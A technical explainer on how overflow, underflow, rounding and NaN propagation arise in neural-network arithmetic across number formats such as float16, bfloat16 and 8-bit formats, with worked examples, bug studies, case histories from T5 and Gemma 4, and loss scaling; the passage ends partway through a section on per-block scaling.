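# Overflow and underflow in neural networks: how they arise and how to certify that computed values stay in range

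## How computers represent the numbers in a neural network

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so every number format has a largest value and a smallest nonzero one. A result beyond the largest value overflows. Depending on the arithmetic, the computer replaces it with infinity, clips it to the largest value, or wraps it around to a number far from the correct one. A nonzero result underflows when it is too small for the format to hold at full precision, so it loses digits or becomes zero.

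A neural network may carry out billions of arithmetic operations to produce a single answer, and one overflow can corrupt that answer without an error message. Engineers who want to use a network in a car or a medical device may therefore need a certificate, which is a proof that computed values stay in range for every input the system is permitted to receive. Any such proof depends on the rules of the number format.

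### Sign, exponent and significand

Most networks compute with floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that gives a power of two, and a significand that gives the digits. The IEEE 754 standard defines the layout of the common formats. In float16, the 16-bit format, the first bit holds the sign, the next five hold the exponent, and the last ten hold the fractional part of the significand.

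Take the bits 1 10001 1010000000. The leading 1 makes the number negative. The exponent field 10001 is 17 in binary, and subtracting float16's fixed bias of 15 leaves an exponent of 2. (The bias lets an unsigned field cover negative powers as well as positive ones.) The last ten bits are the integer 640, and 640/1024 = 0.625. An ordinary number has an unstored 1 in front of the fraction, so the significand is 1.625 and the value is

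−1 × 2^2 × 1.625 = −6.5.

Because of the unstored 1, float16 has eleven bits of precision.

In IEEE-style formats of any size, two exponent patterns have special meanings (UW PLSE, *Taxonomy of Small Floating-Point Formats*, 2025). If the exponent field is all ones, the value is infinity when the fraction is zero and NaN ("not a number") otherwise. If the field is all zeros, the unstored 1 becomes a 0, and the value is either zero or a subnormal number, which is closer to zero than any normal number and has fewer significant digits. The largest finite float16 number therefore has exponent field 30 and a fraction of all ones, which gives 2^15 × (1 + 1023/1024) = 65,504. The smallest positive one is 2^-14 × 1/1024 = 2^-24.

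### The formats in use

PyTorch and TensorFlow, two of the main machine learning libraries, use the 32-bit format float32 by default (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*). Shorter formats save time and memory. Early 16-bit systems used float16, but developers found that training benefits from a wider range, which bfloat16 provided with its eight exponent bits (Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff, 2026, *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning*). Formats of 8 and 4 bits followed. Their names give the number of each kind of bit, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three fraction bits (M is for "mantissa", another word for the fraction).

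| Format | Largest value | Smallest normal | Smallest subnormal | Unit roundoff | Infinity | NaN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | about 3.40 × 10^38 | 2^-126 | 2^-149 | 2^-24 | yes | yes |
| float16 | 65,504 | 2^-14 | 2^-24 | 2^-11 | yes | yes |
| bfloat16 | about 3.39 × 10^38 | 2^-126 | 2^-133 | 2^-8 | yes | yes |
| E5M2 | 57,344 | 2^-14 | 2^-16 | 2^-3 | yes | yes |
| E4M3 | 448 | 2^-6 | 2^-9 | 2^-4 | no | yes |
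| E2M1 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 2^-2 | no | no |

*OCP 8-bit Floating Point Specification (OFP8)* (Micikevicius, Oberman and colleagues, 2023) gives the ranges of the 8-bit formats, and *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) gives the range of E2M1. Both are from the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body for data-centre hardware. The largest values in the top three rows follow from a formula for IEEE 754 formats, which *FLoPS* (Chang, Park and Lim, 2026) restates. With p bits of precision and a largest exponent emax, the largest finite value is (2^p − 1) × 2^(emax − p + 1). For float16, this is 2047 × 2^5 = 65,504.

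Float16 has such a small range that even 256 squared overflows. Bfloat16 has almost the same range as float32 but only eight bits of precision. E4M3 has no infinity because its designers used the bit patterns usually reserved for it to represent larger finite numbers. E2M1 has only fifteen distinct values (0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6), so in practice a block of these numbers shares a scale factor that multiplies them all.

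The narrow formats also differ in what overflow produces. Micikevicius and colleagues require two modes for conversion from a wider format. In the saturating mode, infinity and values that are too large become the largest finite value. In the non-saturating mode, they become infinity in E5M2 and NaN in E4M3. For E2M1, Rouhani and colleagues require support for clipping to ±6 and leave the conversion of NaN to the implementer. Every E2M1 value is finite, so proving finiteness gives no information about overflow, and a useful proof would show that no value needed clipping.

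IEEE is developing a common standard for machine-learning number formats, under a project called P3109 that it authorised in February 2023 and lists as active. According to IEEE's *P3109* page, the standard is needed because machine learning is often used in safety-critical systems, while its builders work from inconsistent assumptions about arithmetic. Version 4.0 of the draft, IEEE's *Interim Report on Binary Floating-point Formats for Machine Learning* (2026), is dated 26 June 2026, and version 4.1 followed on 14 September. The P3109 formats are similar but not identical to the OCP ones. The largest finite value is 224 in the signed 8-bit format with four bits of precision and infinities, compared with 448 in E4M3. It is 3 in the 4-bit format that the June draft makes mandatory, compared with 6 in E2M1. Fitzgibbon and colleagues say the ranges generally differ by about a factor of two,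 and warn that converting an existing model directly might lose too much accuracy.

The P3109 draft standard is still changing. Under the June draft, a value too large for that 4-bit format becomes 3 if the user has chosen rounding to nearest without saturation. Fitzgibbon and colleagues, who describe version 4.1, say the result is NaN in the same case. Anyone who certifies a network for P3109 hardware therefore has to say which draft they used.

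### Rounding and underflow

The exact result of an operation usually falls between two representable numbers. By default the computer rounds to the nearer one, or in a tie to the one whose significand is even. Between 2048 and 4096, neighbouring float16 numbers are 2 apart, so 2049 and 2051 are both ties; 2049 rounds down to 2048 and 2051 rounds up to 2052. IEEE 754 also defines rounding upward, downward and toward zero. The first two are useful for proofs because they give guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the exact result.

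The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error that one rounding to nearest can cause in the normal range. For a format with p bits of precision, u = 2^-p. If ∘ stands for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, then

computed(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

as long as the result neither overflows nor underflows. In float16 each operation is thus good to about one part in 2,000, and in E4M3 to one part in 16.

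The rounding mode also determines where overflow begins. In float16, the next step above the largest finite value, 65,504, would be 65,536, and the midpoint between them is 65,520. When rounding to nearest, exact results between 65,504 and 65,520 round down to 65,504, and results of 65,520 or more become infinity. When rounding toward zero, finite results in both ranges become 65,504.

The relative error bound fails near zero. Subnormal numbers are evenly spaced, 2^-24 apart in float16, so the absolute error is at most half that spacing while the relative error grows. This slow loss of digits is called gradual underflow. For example, a product of exactly 2^-25 is halfway between zero and the smallest subnormal and rounds to zero, which gives a relative error of 100 percent. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, accounts for underflow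 with a second constant, half the smallest subnormal, which bounds the absolute error of a multiplication or division with a subnormal result. Addition doesn't need this constant because every float16 number is a whole multiple of 2^-24, so a sum in the subnormal range is exact.

Some hardware and software flushes subnormals to zero instead. In float16, this raises the possible absolute error from 2^-25 to almost 2^-14, a factor of roughly two thousand. Flushing also breaks a rule that programmers rely on, that x − y is zero only if x equals y. Let x = 1.5 × 2^-14 and y = 2^-14. Their difference, 2^-15, is subnormal. Flushing turns it into 0, so a program that checks x ≠ y before dividing by x − y still divides by zero. According to Fitzgibbon and colleagues, all known 8-bit implementations keep subnormals, and every P3109 format with more than one bit of precision includes them. A vendor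 may still supply operations that flush if it declares them as approximate, so the format alone does not determine whether subnormals are kept.

### Infinity and NaN

Arithmetic with infinity follows the rules for limits where a limit exists. Infinity plus a finite number is infinity, and a finite number divided by infinity is 0. Operations with no single sensible answer give NaN, including infinity minus infinity, zero times infinity, infinity divided by infinity, and the square root of a negative number. Any sum or product with a NaN in it is also NaN, so one NaN can spread through everything computed from it. Dividing 1 by 0 gives infinity under IEEE 754 but NaN under the P3109 draft, because the draft has no negative zero and the infinity could have either sign.

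A safety check that compares numbers can miss a NaN. In IEEE 754 arithmetic, x < y, x > y and x = y are all false if either side is NaN, so a NaN does not equal itself. A monitor that raises an alarm when x > 1000 therefore misses a NaN, but it would catch one if it raised an alarm unless x ≤ 1000.

Some infinities are deliberate. Programmers of transformers, the architecture behind language models, add minus infinity to the scores of positions that the network must ignore, because the exponential of minus infinity is exactly 0. A large negative finite number is a poor substitute because the ignored position can still contribute to the result. In the June P3109 draft, IEEE gives the example of two scores, −224 and a "masked" one at −240. To avoid overflow, code subtracts the maximum score before taking exponentials. This leaves 0 and −16, so the masked position contributes exp(−16), about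 10^-7, instead of 0. A certificate of finiteness has to explicitly exempt deliberate infinities and show that they do not spread further than intended.

### Why the order of addition matters

In exact arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 1 in any order, but in float32 the result depends on the order. Float32 numbers just above 2^24 = 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so 2^24 + 1 lies halfway between two of them and rounds to the one with an even significand, 2^24. Subtracting 2^24 then gives 0. Computing 2^24 − 2^24 first and then adding 1 gives 1.

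The order of operations can also determine whether a sum overflows. In float16, evaluating 60,000 + 60,000 − 60,000 from left to right gives infinity, because the intermediate sum of 120,000 overflows. If the subtraction is done first, no value exceeds 60,000. A bound on the final sum therefore does not guarantee that the partial sums stay in range.

The size of the possible error depends on the numbers that go into a sum, even when they cancel. For n numbers added one after another in any order, without overflow, the error is at most

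((1 + u)^(n−1) − 1) × (|x1| + … + |xn|).

The IEEE draft uses this factor in its suggested accuracy statements for sums. In the float32 example, the magnitudes add up to about 2^25 and the bound is about 4, so an error of 1 is not unusual. The programmer often can't control the order of operations. Rouhani and colleagues leave the order within a dot product to the implementer, so two machines may legitimately return different results.

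### A network as a graph of operations

A neural network is a graph in which each node is an operation and each edge carries an array of numbers from one operation to the next. In a simple layer, the network multiplies its input z by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b called the bias, and applies an activation function φ to each entry:

a = Wz + b, output = φ(a).

A layer's bias is unrelated to the exponent bias of a number format. ReLU, a common activation, replaces negative numbers with 0. Each entry of Wz is a dot product, which is a sum of many products. The hardware register that holds the running sum is called the accumulator.

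Ordinary networks also use two operations that matter for numerical safety, normalisation and softmax, which between them involve squares, exponentials and divisions. Normalisation rescales a list of numbers to a standard spread. A typical version subtracts the mean and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that keeps the divisor away from zero. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1 by computing exp(xi) for each score xi and dividing by the total of these exponentials.

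The graph alone is the architecture, and an architecture with particular weights is a model. Training is the search for good weights. A program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error of its answers, works backwards through the graph to find how each weight affects that error, and adjusts the weights slightly. These adjustments depend on gradients, which are often tiny, so underflow is a particular concern in training. Inference is the use of the finished model, with the weights fixed and only the inputs varying. A certificate for one trained model has to cover all its permitted inputs, while one for an architecture or for training also has to cover a range of weights.

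### Three claims that a certificate may make

Someone who certifies a network's arithmetic may be claiming any of three things, always for a stated valid range, meaning the inputs or weights that the proof assumes can occur:

- every value in the computation is finite;
- the result is accurate, within a stated distance of what exact arithmetic would give;
- the decision is unchanged, so that the network picks the same class or action as it would in exact arithmetic.

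A computed value can be finite and still be inaccurate. If a float32 network computes the score of class A as 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, from left to right, the result is 0 instead of 1, even though every value along the way is finite and far below the overflow limit.

An inaccurate score may not change the network's decision. Suppose class A's exact score is 1 but rounding makes it 0. A still wins if the rival class B scores −3, but loses if B scores 0.5. Rounding cannot change the decision if every computed score is within e of its exact value and the winner leads by more than 2e.

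Even a tiny rounding error can change a decision when the scores are nearly tied. Manino and colleagues give the example of the SoftSign activation, x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x increases in exact arithmetic. In float32, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. An error of less than one ten-millionth puts the two results in the wrong order.

Murray shows that a trained network can lose much of its numerical accuracy and still make most of the same decisions. Murray took a float32 classifier for MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer, and had the output layer subtract the effect. The two changes would very nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, but in float32 the large numbers cause rounding errors, and the gap between the computed and exact outputs grew about a millionfold. The network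 still classified 98.33 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40 percent before. Most decisions must have stayed the same, since changing a correct one would have lowered the score. However, this result covers only one set of test images, and a certificate must also hold for untested inputs.

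## Where overflow and underflow arise and what they do to outputs

Certifying a network's arithmetic starts with finding the operations that can fail. Most failures start in an exponential, logarithm, division, square root, square or long sum. For most of these, the number format determines the input at which the operation fails.

### Thresholds by operation

The thresholds below follow from the ranges of the two formats, assuming rounding to nearest and hardware that keeps subnormal numbers.

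| Operation | Fails in float16 when | Fails in float32 when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(x) | x > 11.09 | x > 88.72 | infinity |
| exp(x) | x < −17.33 | x < −103.97 | 0 |
| log(x) | x = 0 | x = 0 | minus infinity |
| log(x) or √x | x < 0 | x < 0 | NaN |
| 1/x | 0 < x ≤ 2^-16 | 0 < x ≤ 2^-128 | infinity |
| 1/√x | x = 0 | x = 0 | infinity |
| x² | x is ±256 or beyond | x is ±2^64 or beyond | infinity |
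| x² | x is within ±1.7 × 10^-4 | x is within ±2.6 × 10^-23 | 0 |

The exponential has the tightest upper limit on its input. It overflows above about 88.7 in both float32 and bfloat16, as Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2020) note in *Accurately Computing the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*.

A function that contains an exponential can overflow when the exponential does. Softplus, log(1 + e^x), is a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to x when x is large. Evaluated directly in float16, it gives infinity once x passes 11.09. A June 2026 post on Apple's developer forum, *Silent FP16 Overflow in coremltools*, reports that the Neural Engine, which runs networks in float16 on Apple's chips, returns 0 once x passes about 10.4, where the correct value is also about 10.4. This is more misleading than infinity. It also happens before float16 reaches its limit, since e^10.4 is only about 33,000.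 The equivalent formula max(x, 0) + log(1 + exp(−|x|)) avoids the problem because it never takes the exponential of a positive number.

A logarithm often fails because an earlier result underflowed. *DeepStability* (Kloberdanz, Kloberdanz and Le, 2022) collects numerical fixes from the code of PyTorch and TensorFlow, including one for the logarithm of a determinant. For a 512-by-512 matrix with very small entries, the determinant was about 10^-2918, which rounds to 0 in any common format, so the faulty code returned minus infinity instead of about −6,719. Adding the logarithms of the determinant's factors avoids computing the product that underflows.

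Division overflows when the divisor is too small, even if it is not zero. The reciprocal square root, which normalisation layers use, fails in float16 only at zero or below, because even the smallest positive number, 2^-24, has a reciprocal square root of only 4,096. The constant ε in √(variance + ε) prevents that failure only if ε stays nonzero in the format. An ε of 10^-8 rounds to 0 in float16. Values of 10^-5 and 10^-6 are subnormal, so hardware that flushes subnormals turns them into 0 as well.

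Rounding can also push a computed variance below zero. One common formula takes the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is never negative in exact arithmetic. Consider the float16 numbers 1 + 1/1024 and 1 + 2/1024:

- The squares round to 1 + 2/1024 and 1 + 4/1024, and their mean is 1 + 3/1024.
- The sum of the two numbers, 2 + 3/1024, is a tie and rounds up to 2 + 4/1024. The computed mean is therefore 1 + 2/1024, and its square rounds to 1 + 4/1024.
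- The computed variance is −1/1024. Adding an ε of 10^-5 leaves it negative, and its square root is NaN.

Kloberdanz and colleagues list naive variance formulas among the unstable methods that developers replaced.

Squaring can also cause overflow in normalisation. Many language models use root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm), which divides each entry by √(mean of the squares + ε) without first subtracting the mean. In float16, squaring a single entry of 256 overflows. Smaller entries can also cause overflow when their squares are summed. For example, if 1,024 entries all equal 8, their squares add up to 65,536.

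A long sum can also stop growing. If a program keeps adding 1 to a float16 total, the total stops at 2,048, because 2,049 is halfway between the float16 values 2,048 and 2,050 and rounds back down. In bfloat16, the total stops at 256.

Each transformer layer adds its output to its input through a residual connection, so the running vector, called the hidden state, can grow from layer to layer until an addition overflows. Additions lose precision before they overflow. Neighbouring float16 numbers above 32,768 are 32 apart, so a layer's contribution to an entry of that size is rounded away if it is smaller than 16. Some layers also multiply two vectors entry by entry, and in float16 the product of two entries of 256 overflows.

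### Softmax and log-sum-exp

Given scores x1, …, xn, the probability that softmax assigns to the jth is

softmax(x)_j = exp(xj) / (exp(x1) + … + exp(xn)).

The result always lies between 0 and 1, but the exponentials used to compute it can overflow. Kloberdanz and colleagues ran this formula as written, in float32, on the scores 10, 100 and 1,000. The exponentials of 100 and 1,000 overflow, so the sum is infinite and the program returns 0, NaN and NaN. Very negative scores cause underflow instead. For −1,000, −10,000 and −1,000,000, every exponential becomes 0, so every output is 0/0, which is NaN.

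Even a small network can produce scores whose exponentials overflow in float16. Blanchard and colleagues trained a float32 classifier on MNIST and took the 2,500 score vectors it computed for its validation images. The scores ranged from about −19 to +20. The sum of exponentials overflowed for 475 of the vectors (19 percent) in simulated float16 arithmetic and for none in simulated bfloat16.

The standard remedy is to subtract the largest score, a, from every score first:

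softmax(x)_j = exp(xj − a) / (exp(x1 − a) + … + exp(xn − a)).

This is the original formula with its numerator and denominator multiplied by exp(−a), so the result is the same in exact arithmetic. The largest exponent is now 0, every exponential lies between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 1 and n. For 10, 100 and 1,000, the program returns 0, 0 and 1.

A certificate that relies on this formula must still state some conditions. In float16, the sum could overflow if more than 65,504 scores were nearly equal, which is conceivable for a language model with a large vocabulary. If a score is already plus infinity, the subtraction computes infinity minus infinity and gives NaN. The same happens if every score in a row is masked with minus infinity, because the maximum is then also minus infinity.

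Subtraction can magnify earlier rounding errors, so Blanchard and colleagues examined whether the shift reduces accuracy. Ignoring terms of order u², they bounded the error relative to the largest probability by (n + 3)u for the plain formula and (n + 2 + 2(xmax − xmin))u for the shifted one, where xmax and xmin are the largest and smallest scores. They conclude that the shift is safe, because the large terms in its bound come from scores far below the maximum, whose exponentials are tiny. Both bounds become useless in float16 when n reaches about 2,048, which is 1/u. They are also pessimistic, since under probabilistic models of rounding a small multiple of √n can very likely replace n.

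Shifting does not remove underflow. In float16, any score more than about 17.3 below the maximum gets a probability of exactly 0. This hardly matters for the softmax itself, because the true probability is below 3 × 10^-8, but it matters if the next operation is a logarithm. Classifier training usually uses cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. Suppose two classes have scores of 0 and −20 and the second is correct. Float16 softmax returns 1 and 0, so the computed loss is infinite when it should be about 20.

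The solution is to combine the logarithm and the softmax into one formula, so that the program never forms the tiny probability:

log softmax(x)_j = xj − a − log(exp(x1 − a) + … + exp(xn − a)).

In the example, this gives −20 − 0 − log(1 + 0) = −20. The two terms subtracted from xj add up to the log-sum-exp function, log(exp(x1) + … + exp(xn)), in shifted form.

Without the shift, log-sum-exp can overflow at lower scores than a single exponential. If n scores are equal, the exact sum of their exponentials passes 65,504 when each score exceeds about 11.09 − ln n. That limit is 7.62 for 32 scores, close to the 7.63 in the Apple forum post, and 0.78 for a vocabulary of 30,000 words.

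The shifted version can still lose a small term. With scores of 0 and −8, the sum inside the logarithm is about 1.000335. This rounds to 1 in float16, so the computed loss for the top class is exactly 0. Blanchard and colleagues therefore leave out the largest term, which is always 1, and pass the sum of the other terms to log1p, a library function that computes log(1 + s) accurately for small s.

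Some libraries compute softmax by taking the exponential of the log-softmax formula, which avoids a division. Blanchard and colleagues advise against this because an absolute error in an exponent becomes a relative error in the result. In float16, rounding an exponent between −16 and −8 can cause an error of up to 2^-8, which changes the probability by about 0.4 percent, or eight times the unit roundoff. The division-free formula also gave larger errors in most of their tests. *Formally Verified Rounding Errors* (2024) later provided formally verified rounding-error bounds for log-sum-exp.

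### How one infinity becomes NaN and spreads

An infinity can disappear harmlessly in a later division, but in a normalisation layer it becomes NaN. If the vector (∞, 3, 4) enters an RMSNorm layer, the mean of the squares is infinite, so the layer divides every entry by infinity. The finite entries become 0, and infinity divided by infinity is NaN, which leaves (NaN, 0, 0). In a layer that also subtracts the mean, every output becomes NaN. The mean is infinite, so subtracting it turns the first entry into NaN, which makes the variance NaN and therefore every output too.

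Some implementations convert the vector to float32 before squaring its entries. This stops the squares of float16 numbers from overflowing, but it cannot restore an entry that is already infinite.

The next matrix multiplication spreads the NaN. Each output is a dot product over the whole vector, so every output is NaN, even if the weight multiplying the NaN is 0. In a transformer, attention can then spread the NaN to other positions in the text, because it computes each position's output as a weighted average over positions, with weights from a softmax. One NaN score makes the softmax denominator NaN, so every weight in that row becomes NaN. Masking may not prevent this spread, because adding minus infinity to a NaN score gives NaN, and multiplying a NaN by a weight of 0 also gives NaN.

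In training, a NaN can permanently destroy the model. Kloberdanz and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with the plain softmax formula. For one image, the network gave the correct class a probability of 1.0, while the probability of another class underflowed to 0. To find the gradient, the program divided each class's label (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others) by that class's probability. For the underflowed class this was 0/0. The resulting NaN passed into the weights, and every later output was NaN. The network had classified the image correctly, so monitoring its accuracy would not have revealed the problem beforehand. The researchers also found that Keras and PyTorch continue training after the parameters become NaN.

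A NaN alone is not enough to identify its cause. *Orion* (2026), which presents a system for training language models on Apple's Neural Engine, describes fixing three interacting bugs in earlier software whose training runs always diverged to NaN after the first step. In one bug, large float16 values overflowed and passed through softmax and cross-entropy, producing a NaN loss. In another, unrelated to overflow, the software compiled its programs before loading the saved weights, so it ran with outdated ones.

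### Failures that leave no trace

A NaN is easy to detect, but other failures produce ordinary finite numbers. For example, if the vector (300, 3, 4) enters a normalisation layer that works entirely in float16, 300 squared overflows to infinity, the layer divides every entry by infinity, and the output is (0, 0, 0). A check for infinity or NaN at the layer's output would miss this error.

Saturation can erase the difference between class scores in the same way. If two classes have scores of 500 and 900 and a program stores them in E4M3 with saturation, both scores become 448. Softmax then gives each class a probability of one half, although in exact arithmetic it would give the second class a probability of almost 1.

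Underflow to zero is also silent. For example, when a gradient underflows during training, the corresponding weight stops updating. Engineers counter this by scaling up the loss.

When an integer computation overflows, the result can wrap around. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in CuPy, a numerical library for graphics processors (GPUs). A convolution of 257 with 1 should have returned 257, but CuPy computed it in 8-bit integers, which hold values up to 255, and returned 1.

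Software can also hide a NaN that has already occurred. *XAMT* (2025) presents a tool that compares equivalent functions in different machine learning libraries. In one comparison, the input was a complex number whose real and imaginary parts were both NaN. PyTorch and JAX returned NaN, while TensorFlow returned 0.0. An engineer who relies on NaN to detect errors therefore has to check that every library function passes it on.

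According to Rathnasuriya and colleagues, CPUs record overflow and other exceptions in status flags, but GPUs have no such flags. Unless the programmer adds a check, the program continues with an infinity or a 0.

### How often developers report these faults

Kloberdanz and colleagues catalogued the faults of this kind that developers had found by 2022. They searched the commit histories of PyTorch and TensorFlow, read the results and kept the 252 commits that concerned numerical stability.

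| Error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow | 118 | 46.8% |
| Loss of precision | 86 | 34.1% |
| Overflow and underflow | 19 | 7.5% |
| Underflow | 16 | 6.3% |
| Other combinations of these | 5 | 2.0% |
| Invalid input | 2 | 0.8% |
| Not applicable | 6 | 2.4% |

The paper reports underflow as 16 percent in its text, but 16 is the number of underflow cases in its table. With combinations counted, overflow appears in 141 cases and underflow in 37.

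These counts are a poor guide to how often each error occurs in practice. The researchers included "overflow" and "underflow" in their search terms but dropped "precision" and "NaN" from the TensorFlow search because their original keywords returned too many irrelevant results. Some of the overflows involve integers, such as a word counter that fails on texts of more than two billion words. Developers also record only the faults they notice, and an underflow to zero is easy to miss.

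Later studies cover newer software but classify faults differently, so their counts do not show a trend. Rathnasuriya and colleagues examined 397 numerical bugs in GPU programs, reported between January 2020 and June 2024. They attribute 31 to overflow or underflow and another 48 to infinities and NaNs. Most of the rest involve number types or operations that the software did not support properly. In 179 cases, the symptom was a wrong result rather than an error message or a slow program.

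*Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,530 of 25,709 bug reports, about 6 percent, as problems of numerical stability and precision. The share is higher among silent errors, which give no warning. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run language models for users, and traced about 19 percent to numerical precision.

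For *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems*, Gao, Bi and colleagues (2026) read 300 reports about the low-level GPU code behind language models. They conclude that current testing and debugging often cannot identify low-precision numerical problems.

### T5 in float16

T5 is a family of Google language models that many people run with Hugging Face's Transformers library. For a long time, most T5 models produced NaN in float16, in both training and inference. Hugging Face's developers explained the cause in a forum announcement, *T5 fp16 issue is fixed*. Of the models they tested, only t5-small, the smallest of the original series, had worked in float16.

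In the other models, infinities first appeared in the hidden state after the last matrix multiplication of a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. The next normalisation layer turned them into NaN. In three of the larger models, infinities also appeared at the residual addition after attention.

The developers' repair checked for infinities at these points and, if it found any, clipped the values to 1,000 below the float16 maximum. True values of 70,000 and 700,000 would both become about 64,500, so the clipped values were finite but inaccurate. The repair still seemed to work when the developers had the models summarise news articles and scored the summaries with ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs they share with reference summaries. T5-base scored 18.37 in float16 and 18.39 in float32, and t5-large scored 19.27 and 19.23. These scores are averages,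 so individual summaries may still have changed.

Users kept reporting NaN, particularly with the multilingual version, mT5. One of them, who was training in mixed precision, found a gap in the repair. The feed-forward block ran in float16 and overflowed, but the residual addition after it ran in float32. The clipping code acted only on float16 values, so it skipped the result, and the infinity passed to the next layer. Three years after the announcement, another user reported that t5-large still did not work in float16 and was advised to use bfloat16.

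### Gemma 4's image encoder

In 2026, two of Google's larger Gemma 4 models, with 31 billion and 26 billion parameters, failed to describe images when run in float16. A user who sent a picture through vLLM got back only padding tokens, the filler symbols that software uses to make texts equal in length. The model produced 50 of them, the maximum the request allowed, and vLLM logged no warning.

Contributors to vLLM and Transformers each traced the fault to the end of the image encoder, the part of the model that turns a picture into vectors. There the encoder multiplies each vector by about 33.9, the square root of its 1,152 entries, then subtracts a stored constant from each entry and rescales the result.

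The two contributors disagree about which operation overflows. In vLLM, *Fix vision fp16 overflow* (wenqiangire-commits, 2026) attributes the overflow to the subtraction. The stored constants reach about 54,000 in magnitude, and subtracting one can push a value past 65,504. The result is minus infinity, which a later RMSNorm layer turns into NaN. In Transformers, *Fix float16 overflow in Gemma4 vision pooler* (Bluear7878, 2026) attributes the overflow to the multiplication before the subtraction. It says the features are already so large that the product overflows, although the subtraction would have brought it back into range.

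The multiplication seems the more likely cause, though each operation could overflow on different entries. The subtraction is meant to centre the features, so the products should normally lie near the constants. A product near 54,000 needs to be only about 21 percent larger to overflow. For the subtraction of 54,000 to overflow, the product would have to be below about −11,500, far from the constant. The repairs don't show which operation overflowed, because each moves both operations out of float16. Recording the values before and after each operation would show this.

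Bluear7878 measured the effect on 200 questions from MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images. In float16, the unrepaired model overflowed on every question and scored 42 percent. With the repair, it scored 91 percent, compared with 91.5 percent in bfloat16. Bluear7878 attributes the 42 percent to a fallback used when every output was NaN, not to any real ability, so an engineer who saw only that score might have missed the overflow and concluded that the model was weak.

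The vLLM proposal, which runs the whole image encoder in bfloat16 (or float32 on hardware without bfloat16), was still open on 10 May 2026. The Transformers proposal, which does the multiplication and the subtraction in float32, was still open on 30 May. Its author also suggested dividing the stored constants by 33.9 and multiplying only at the end, which would reduce the largest constant to about 1,600 and keep the encoder from ever forming the large product.

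## Choosing number formats and scale factors

Engineers dealt with the overflows in T5 and Gemma 4 partly by switching from float16 to bfloat16, which uses more of its 16 bits for the exponent. Each extra exponent bit roughly squares the largest value a format can hold, and each extra significand bit halves the rounding error, so for a fixed number of bits, more range means less precision.

### Range against precision

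Float16 turns 70,000 into infinity, while bfloat16 stores it as 70,144, an error of 0.2 percent. Near 1, float16 is more precise. The next number above 1 is about 1.001 in float16 and about 1.008 in bfloat16, so float16 stores 1.003 as about 1.0029, while bfloat16 rounds it to 1.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) explains that bfloat16 became the standard for training large language models because engineers can usually substitute it for float32 without rescaling. It is also easier to prove that values are finite in bfloat16 than in float16. If the values are known to fit in float16, however, float16 gives tighter accuracy bounds because its unit roundoff is eight times smaller.

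### Loss scaling

Gradients often underflow to 0 in float16, whose smallest positive number is about 6 × 10^-8. Loss scaling prevents this by making all the gradients larger during the calculation. Each gradient is a derivative of the loss, so multiplying the loss by a factor S multiplies every gradient by S. The training program does the following:

1. It multiplies the loss by S.
2. It works backwards through the network as usual, which produces gradients S times larger.
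3. It divides the gradients by S and updates the weights.

Float16 rounds a gradient of 10^-8 to 0. With a scale factor of S = 1,024, the scaled gradient is about 1.02 × 10^-5, which float16 can store. Dividing the stored value by 1,024 gives 1.001 × 10^-8, an error of about 0.1 percent. The division must use a wider format such as float32, or the result would underflow again.

A larger S keeps smaller gradients from underflowing but lowers the size at which gradients overflow. At S = 1,024, any gradient above about 64 becomes infinity. Most programs therefore use dynamic scaling. If a gradient overflows, the program skips the weight update and lowers S, and after a long enough run without overflow it raises S again. Suppose S starts at 65,536, the program halves it after each overflow, and the largest gradient stays at 2. The scaled gradient is first 131,072 and then 65,536, and both overflow.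 When S reaches 16,384, the scaled gradient is 32,768, which fits, so training resumes after two skipped updates.

An occasional skipped step is normal. HiAscend's *Floating-Point Exception Detection*, a guide to Huawei's Ascend chips, advises engineers to look for a fault when the scale falls many times or drops straight to 1. At S = 1, scaling no longer enlarges any values, so any further overflow comes from the network's own values. The guide recommends investigating even a few overflows when the scale is fixed.

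Some hardware can hide overflow by saturating. According to HiAscend, one older line of Ascend training products always does this, so a result that is too large becomes ±65,504. A loss scaler that tests only for infinity and NaN would miss the overflow and apply the wrong gradient.

Skipped steps waste a lot of computation in reinforcement learning, because the model must first generate the text it learns from. Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, trained a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on software engineering tasks. Float16 overflowed frequently even at S = 1,024, a low scale by pretraining standards, and each overflow wasted the text generated for that step. One of their runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems skipped no steps. A loss scale that works for one model and task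 may therefore fail for another.

### Scaling a tensor or a block

Eight-bit and four-bit formats have so little range that programs usually divide values by a scale factor before converting them and multiply by it afterwards. Per-tensor scaling uses one factor for a whole array, while per-block scaling uses one for each small group of values, typically 32 in the Microscaling (MX) formats.

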